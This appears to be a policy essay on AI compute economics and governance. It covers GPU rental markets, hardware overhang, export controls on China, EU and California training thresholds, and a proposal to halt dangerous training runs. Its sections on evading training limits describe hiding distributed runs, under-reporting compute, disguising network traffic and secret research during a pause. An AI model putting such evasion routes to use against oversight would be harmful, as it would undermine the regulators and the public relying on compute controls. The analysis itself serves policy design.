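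Growth in customers' spending on AI slowed in the autumn of 2026. American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July but by only 1.5% across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October they spent 1.65% more than in September, although the average price had fallen 21%. If both changes cover the same month, businesses bought about 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of demand of roughly 1.07.

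Other measures are close to that. EconoTimes reported in *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) that a measure of price elasticity on OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* also gives preliminary estimates of short-run elasticities just above one. By the formula above, if the elasticity were 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise the demand for chips by only about a quarter.

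Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks that many business tasks no longer need a smarter model. This resembles Epoch AI's exception, but in this case the models kept improving and customers already had as much capability as they needed. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

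A few months of data are not enough to answer the question, and Glyman himself said the change might not last. The top 1% of spenders account for 80% of token spending on Ramp, so a few companies can move the total. Customers may need longer than a quarter to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. Some of the fall in token prices came from a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, not from greater efficiency. The figures also exclude the compute that developers use for their own training and experiments.

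### What older chips rent for

Rental prices are a more direct guide to what a held stock of chips is worth. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the median advertised price per chip-hour for three groups of chips.

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released from 2020 to 2023, such as the A100 and H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
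| Older chips | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The medians don't follow a fixed set of chips, because the chips on offer changed over those two years. Much of the rise in the top row is probably due to faster chips joining the group. Still, chips that were already one to four years old in 2024 didn't become cheaper to rent over the period, despite better methods and newer hardware.

In the first quarter of 2026, H100 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering, according to the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By late October they were 35% above the January level, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Those figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

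The level of H100 rental prices is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the advertised median for the same week in October at $3.53.

Open-weight models may be one reason older chips have stayed valuable. The data company Ornn argues this in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, which estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Anyone can run an open model on rented chips, including old ones. If Ornn is right, the spread of good open models has made chips more valuable by giving more people a reason to rent them.

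The market weakened in late November. An executive quoted in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. Ornn's index of hourly B200 rents fell much less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies were reselling rented capacity they didn't need, but adds that the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable.

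### Higher spending without more control

Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model with some dangerous ability, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. With an elasticity of 1.5, chip rents would rise to 2.2 times their old level if the number of chips stayed the same. Chip owners would be richer, but the model would cost only about $22 million to train, so many more actors could afford it.

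The same is true for any elasticity. In this model, when efficiency improves by a factor of g = 10, training needs a tenth of the chip time and the rent changes by a factor of g^(1−1/ε). The cost of training therefore falls by a factor of g^(1/ε), which is always more than 1. Higher rents can slow the access effect but can't reverse it. A chip owner can therefore make a lot of money from the same efficiency gains that defeat an attempt to keep others below a fixed level.

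Higher spending also doesn't show that any developer is pulling ahead. If every leading developer doubles its stock, each pays twice as much and none gains on the others. A developer with a large stock can also fail to produce a good model. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic because xAI was unable to make use of it. The data center still earned rent, but by helping a competitor.

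### The costs of holding chips

Accountants commonly spread the cost of AI chips over six years. Late in 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating how long their equipment lasts to make their profits look better. Spreading the cost of $6 billion of chips over six years instead of three cuts the reported yearly cost from $2 billion to $1 billion. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) presents rising rental prices for older Nvidia GPUs as a rebuttal to Burry.

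Andreessen Horowitz found that in October every chip it tracked rented for 9–143% more than a steady six-year decline would imply. But a shortage can make even an inefficient old chip expensive. When supply catches up, customers will abandon the least efficient chips first.

Better methods raise what both old and new chips can do. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes, a buyer who waits four years gets about 3.8 times as many operations for the same money. Electricity adds to the cost of keeping old chips. At a site with a fixed power supply, replacing them with chips that do three times as many operations per watt would triple the site's computing capacity.

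A stock that doesn't grow also becomes a smaller share of the world's total. Second Thoughts estimates that installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a holder with 10% of the world's capacity who bought nothing more would have about 3% after a year and less than 1% after two. Efficiency gains that everyone shares don't slow this decline, so a holder who wants to stay ahead has to keep buying.

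Keeping chips idle is the most expensive way to hold compute in reserve. An owner who left 50,000 H100s unused would give up about $1.2 billion a year at the October transaction price, before counting any savings on electricity.

### Owning and renting

In China in autumn 2026, one seller offered a server with eight H100s for 3.4 million yuan, and the highest monthly rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. The purchase price equals 40 months of rent, before the owner pays for electricity, space and repairs. If rents dropped by a fifth every year, it would take about five years to earn the price back. This comparison is rough because, as SMM warns, a single offer doesn't show the general market price.

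A long lease gives the customer little protection against falling rents. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that one Chinese provider asked for 84,000 yuan a month on a five-year lease, compared with a quote of 87,000 for one year. A customer who signed the five-year lease would pay just over 5 million yuan in total and have to keep paying even if much better chips arrived in the second year.

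With a short lease, the owner takes that risk instead. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month for compute from December 2026. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) relays an analysis suggesting that Anthropic might not renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting. But after an initial period, SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips.

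Renters face the opposite danger, that chips become scarce when they most need them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares looking for a cluster to rent to trying to buy drugs. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents in India rose by 20–70% in a year, which pushed growing AI companies to sign three-year contracts or buy their own chips. A new method that made chips much more useful would probably send every developer to the rental market at once. An owner could start using the method without waiting for chips or asking a supplier that might refuse.

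### A reserve for a method nobody has found yet

The best reason to hold more chips than current work requires is to be able to run a new method at large scale as soon as someone finds it. Researchers call a stock large enough to do this a **hardware overhang**. If a developer with a million chips discovered how to build an AI researcher that needs ten chips, it could have 100,000 of them running almost immediately. A rival with the same discovery but no chips would have to wait for deliveries and perhaps for a new data center.

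An owner can rent out its reserve chips or use them to serve customers, then take them back when a better use comes up. It gives up that revenue only while it uses the chips for that instead, though it can't take back chips it has promised to someone on a long lease.

An overhang worries people who fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Some of them argue that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems always need most of the world's computing hardware. They reason that no single breakthrough could then produce thousands of such systems overnight, so society would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for moving quickly.

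Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that progress may still come in jumps. A system that needed a large part of the world's compute might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of much faster systems could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

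They also point out that finishing a training run can create an overhang by itself, because it frees the chips to run the new model. Racing wouldn't prevent such an overhang. If training took 100,000 chips and each copy needed 13, the developer could run more than 7,000 copies on the day training ended.

Their deeper objection is that building more capable systems quickly doesn't teach anyone how to make them safe. They add that Altman's argument proved hollow when he rushed to build far more computing hardware. His rush to build is evidence about his motives, but it doesn't refute the argument.

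The size of an overhang may still matter, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't show otherwise. A breakthrough would probably have larger immediate effects in a world with a hundred million AI chips than in one with a million. That is a reason to build fewer chips, but developers build more of them when they race.

### Stockpiling before a ban

Barnett warns that governments might also stockpile compute because they expect a worldwide ban on advanced AI and want to keep unmonitored AI after it takes effect. They might refuse to reveal chips in military data centers. A government that hid nothing could have trouble proving it, so its rivals might build hidden stocks as a precaution.

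Many of the usual drawbacks of hoarding chips matter less to a state that hides them during a ban. The state isn't competing for customers, and if the ban also kept newer chips in monitored sites, its old ones would lose less of their value. Efficiency gains would let the hidden chips do more without any new purchases. If methods improved threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what 90,000 could do at the start. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same chips could do what a million could do at the start.

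A pause creates a similar problem if the world keeps building chips. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In his example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. He asks how long the follower, if it secretly resumed work, would take to catch up with the halted leader.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up |
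|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but the follower has more chips in each successive row. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research is four times as fast after two years. When the pause begins, 81% of the follower's progress would come from knowledge that spreads from the leader and 19% from its own research. Quadrupling the research part makes the follower's initial progress about 1.55 times as fast. This advantage grows as the gap closes, because the follower has less to learn from the leader but its own research doesn't slow down.

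A shorter catch-up time gives the leader less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's example, monitoring the agreement stops being worthwhile for the two countries after 18.9 months. If compute doubled every three months, that point would come after 10.9 months. If nobody added chips during the pause, the catch-up time would not shrink.

Gan acknowledges that these numbers depend on assumptions. The six-month lag and the initial 12 months come from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He assumed the growth of compute and the square-root rule, and calculated the 81% from the other inputs. He also invented the value each country places on winning. The direction of the result is more credible than the exact numbers, since more chips would speed up a secret program in almost any model where compute helps research.

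A follower that catches up with a halted leader can still lose. In one version of the example, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader for a while, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability.

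## What export controls and training limits can still achieve

No government has yet tried to enforce a pause like the one in Gan's example. Today's limits on chip exports and large training runs could serve more modest aims: permanently denying others an ability, delaying when they get it, or overseeing whoever reaches it first. Efficiency gains make permanent denial harder every year and shorten any delay. They weaken oversight much less, because the leading developers still need enormous numbers of chips to stay ahead.

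### When control through compute works

Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a developer who could simply copy an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips. TSMC makes most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces.

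According to the same paper, control works best when an ability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and the developer has to use a large data center. Better algorithms weaken the first condition, cheaper chips the second, and distributed training the third. Even so, a regulator can keep identifying the leading developers by their chips long after it can no longer stop others from matching a 2023 model.

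The first condition never held for some specialised models. The 2023 American executive order allowed for this by setting the threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the law forbids runs of that size. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need in later years if training methods became three or ten times as efficient each year. The chip counts assume a 100-day run on H100s that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

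| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold | H100s | FLOP needed at tenfold | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 10^22 | 3 |

After four years at the slower rate, a developer could get the same ability with about an eightieth of the compute the law forbids. To prevent this, the government would have to lower the threshold to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and start policing clusters of a few hundred chips.

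A government that wants to oversee the leaders would instead want to raise the threshold over time. Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that continued for four years, a frontier run would grow from 10^26 to about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, and the old threshold would cover many models that were far from the frontier. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long, so people who agree that one is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

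### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 of the Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The power to designate individual models is more useful for regulating efficient models, though officials have to know that such a model exists.

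The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Raising it would let the Commission concentrate on the leaders, but more of the efficient models would be covered only if the Commission designated them individually.

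California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The revenue test suits a law meant to oversee large companies, but it would do little against a small developer that reached a dangerous ability cheaply.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the Legislature can adopt a change. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General write the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would probably have been quicker.

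In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation warns that this threshold will also become outdated, but assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year. That is well below most recent estimates, so the law may need revising sooner than the Reason Foundation expects.

### Ways around a training limit

A developer can also get more ability without a larger training run, for example by letting a smaller model reason for longer when people use it. A limit on training compute doesn't count that later computation. If reasoning cuts the training compute needed for a task tenfold, as Epoch AI estimated for some tests, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^25, which is no longer above the European threshold.

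Distillation has a similar effect. If the law counts only the run that produced the student model, it misses the much larger amount of compute that went into the teacher.

Distributed training can hide a run, but it doesn't make the run cheaper. A run that needs 29,000 H100s would occupy 58 sites if it were split into clusters of 500 chips, and somebody would still have to obtain all those chips. A government that tracked chip sales might notice a buyer it would miss by watching only data centers. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though he thinks a competent evader might be able to disguise the traffic.

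Regulators would struggle to catch even a developer that simply lied about how much compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European and American rules have relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to check. Software can recognise AI training from a data center's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

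Chip limits hold up better against large-scale use. If one copy of a model needs 13 H100s, a government that wants to run 10,000 copies needs 130,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide. But this protection also weakens as methods improve. If the number of chips needed per copy fell to a third each year, 10,000 copies would need only about 14,000 H100s after two years.

### American chip controls on China

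The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, tightened the rules and barred sales to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

The 2023 rule didn't say whether it covered renting chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented time on them in these countries, and smugglers probably took some to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, but that May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

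The United States then loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a powerful chip, though by late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS changed its rules in January 2026. A company could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China. The government also collected a 25% tariff.

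This time Beijing restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to more than a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

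Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

Two days later a new BIS rule on rented chips took effect. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data center will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s provide. The supplier must find out who the data center's customers are, and a refusal to name them counts as a warning sign.

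The rule also closes other routes. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Foreign factories face tighter conditions when they make chips designed by Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centers that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so they could lawfully continue without one until mid-February 2027.

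The limit still allows a good deal of training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which 757 H100s could perform in five months at the speed assumed in the table. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need almost 40 times as many chips. But if methods improve threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fit under the limit in a little over three years. A cap on chips, like a cap on FLOP, therefore restricts capabilities less as methods improve.

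The rule may also be legally vulnerable. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to export controls, and it supported a bill to give the agency more authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

### Whether the controls have worked

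Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips are good evidence that the controls hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Licensed sales to China had been less than $10 billion a year. Some of the difference comes from customers in the five newly restricted countries, but renting had evidently become at least as important to Chinese companies as buying.

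Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue because other customers were waiting for its latest chips. If so, the rule moves chips from China's suppliers to China's competitors, which would widen the gap by leaving China with fewer chips and its competitors with more.

The controls have also leaked. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed exports of these chips to China. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using them. The patterns may show what kind of chip a developer used, but presumably not how many it had or where they were, so they could not distinguish a chip smuggled into China from one rented in Malaysia.

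Estimates of America's compute range from about three to 16 times China's, but none of them isolates the effect of the controls. American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they had more money to spend. In 2026 Beijing turned away chips that Washington had approved, so China's shortage was partly its own choice. Counts of the chips inside China also leave out those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

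Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing seems to agree, since it limited imports to protect demand for domestic chips. But that also weakens the case for lifting the controls, because if Beijing will leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to protect its own chip industry, it is unlikely to stop building that industry just because it can buy American chips.

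Despite the controls, Chinese developers reached every level of ability that American developers had reached a year earlier, though the controls may have delayed them somewhat. Under the simple formula for the capability lag, if the leader's effective compute grows fortyfold a year, halving a follower's compute adds just over two months to its lag. It also halves the number of copies the follower can run for as long as the restriction lasts. For a government worried about a rival's economy or army, the reduction in copies may matter much more than the two-month delay.

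### The critical period

Heim and Pilz describe a critical period between a leader's discovery of an ability and its spread. The length of this period depends on the fastest way others can get the ability.

Suppose a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold a year. A company limited to 10^25 FLOP reaches the ability after 2.1 years, and a small group limited to 10^24 reaches it after 4.2. But if the company publishes its weights, the small group also has the ability after 2.1 years. If somebody steals the leader's weights, the critical period may end within days. The best open-weight models have been three to ten months behind the leading models, so for most abilities the critical period is probably less than a year.

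Chip controls are therefore not enough on their own. The government also has to protect leading companies' model weights from theft and decide what to do about companies that publish theirs. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of model weights, but BIS formally removed that control in November along with the rest of the rule.

During the critical period, a government first needs to know that the period has begun. A developer may discover a dangerous ability months before it releases the model. Heim and Pilz want governments to be able to require tests for such abilities, and developers to report any worrying results. Barnett also proposes protecting whistleblowers and placing permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. As long as only a few developers have the ability, supervising them covers most of the danger.

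The government can then help defenders prepare or try to make the period longer. For abilities that strongly favour an attacker, Heim and Pilz recommend developing in advance ways to restrict compute. Such rules can take years to write. BIS barred sales for Chinese companies in third countries in October 2023 but did not write an explicit rule on cloud rental until November 2026. A government that began drafting such a rule only when a dangerous ability appeared would probably finish too late.

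Rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, while a chip that a customer owns is hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that cloud companies could require a safety audit before giving anyone access to a very large cluster. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centers. The BIS rule discourages Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which may make them rely more on chips inside China, where American officials can see much less. The rule's text does not cover chips they rent inside the United States.

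### Barnett's plan for stopping dangerous training

Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training an AI system that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. Under his plan, countries would ban training runs above a threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centers, and restrict research that made the threshold less effective, such as work on distributed training. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, as long as nobody had yet built a dangerous one.

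For now, he is asking governments only to find existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment away from countries that are unlikely to cooperate, fund better monitoring, and start talks between the United States and China. He considers these steps a small burden compared with losing the option to stop.

The full plan would have much greater drawbacks. Countries that didn't trust the monitoring might demand to see everything their rivals ran, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they might switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of existing AI as well. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases enforcement might require military force. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that hackers could exploit any mechanism for disabling chips remotely,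 and that governments could abuse central control over compute.

The technology is also far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the run that takes 29,000 H100s today would need about 70 after five and a half years and four or five after eight. The plan would have to start with cruder monitoring, such as inspectors and cameras, and it would soon fail unless governments also slowed the improvement in training methods.

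Limits on research are therefore essential, but they are also the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can find a data center by its size and power use, but a research group may need only a few people and a small cluster. Some countries would refuse to open classified laboratories, and a country with no secret program would find it hard to prove that it had none. Researchers could also move to a country that had not joined the agreement.

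Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a better training method would be harder for inspectors to find than a nuclear weapon, because a researcher can keep it on a laptop.

Even a research ban that some people evaded would slow progress somewhat, because leading developers would stop publishing their methods and a secret group would have to work without everyone else's discoveries. The danger is that one country might cheat successfully while the others complied. If its secret program made training three times as efficient each year, then after four years it could use 360 chips to train a model that the other countries believed would take 29,000.
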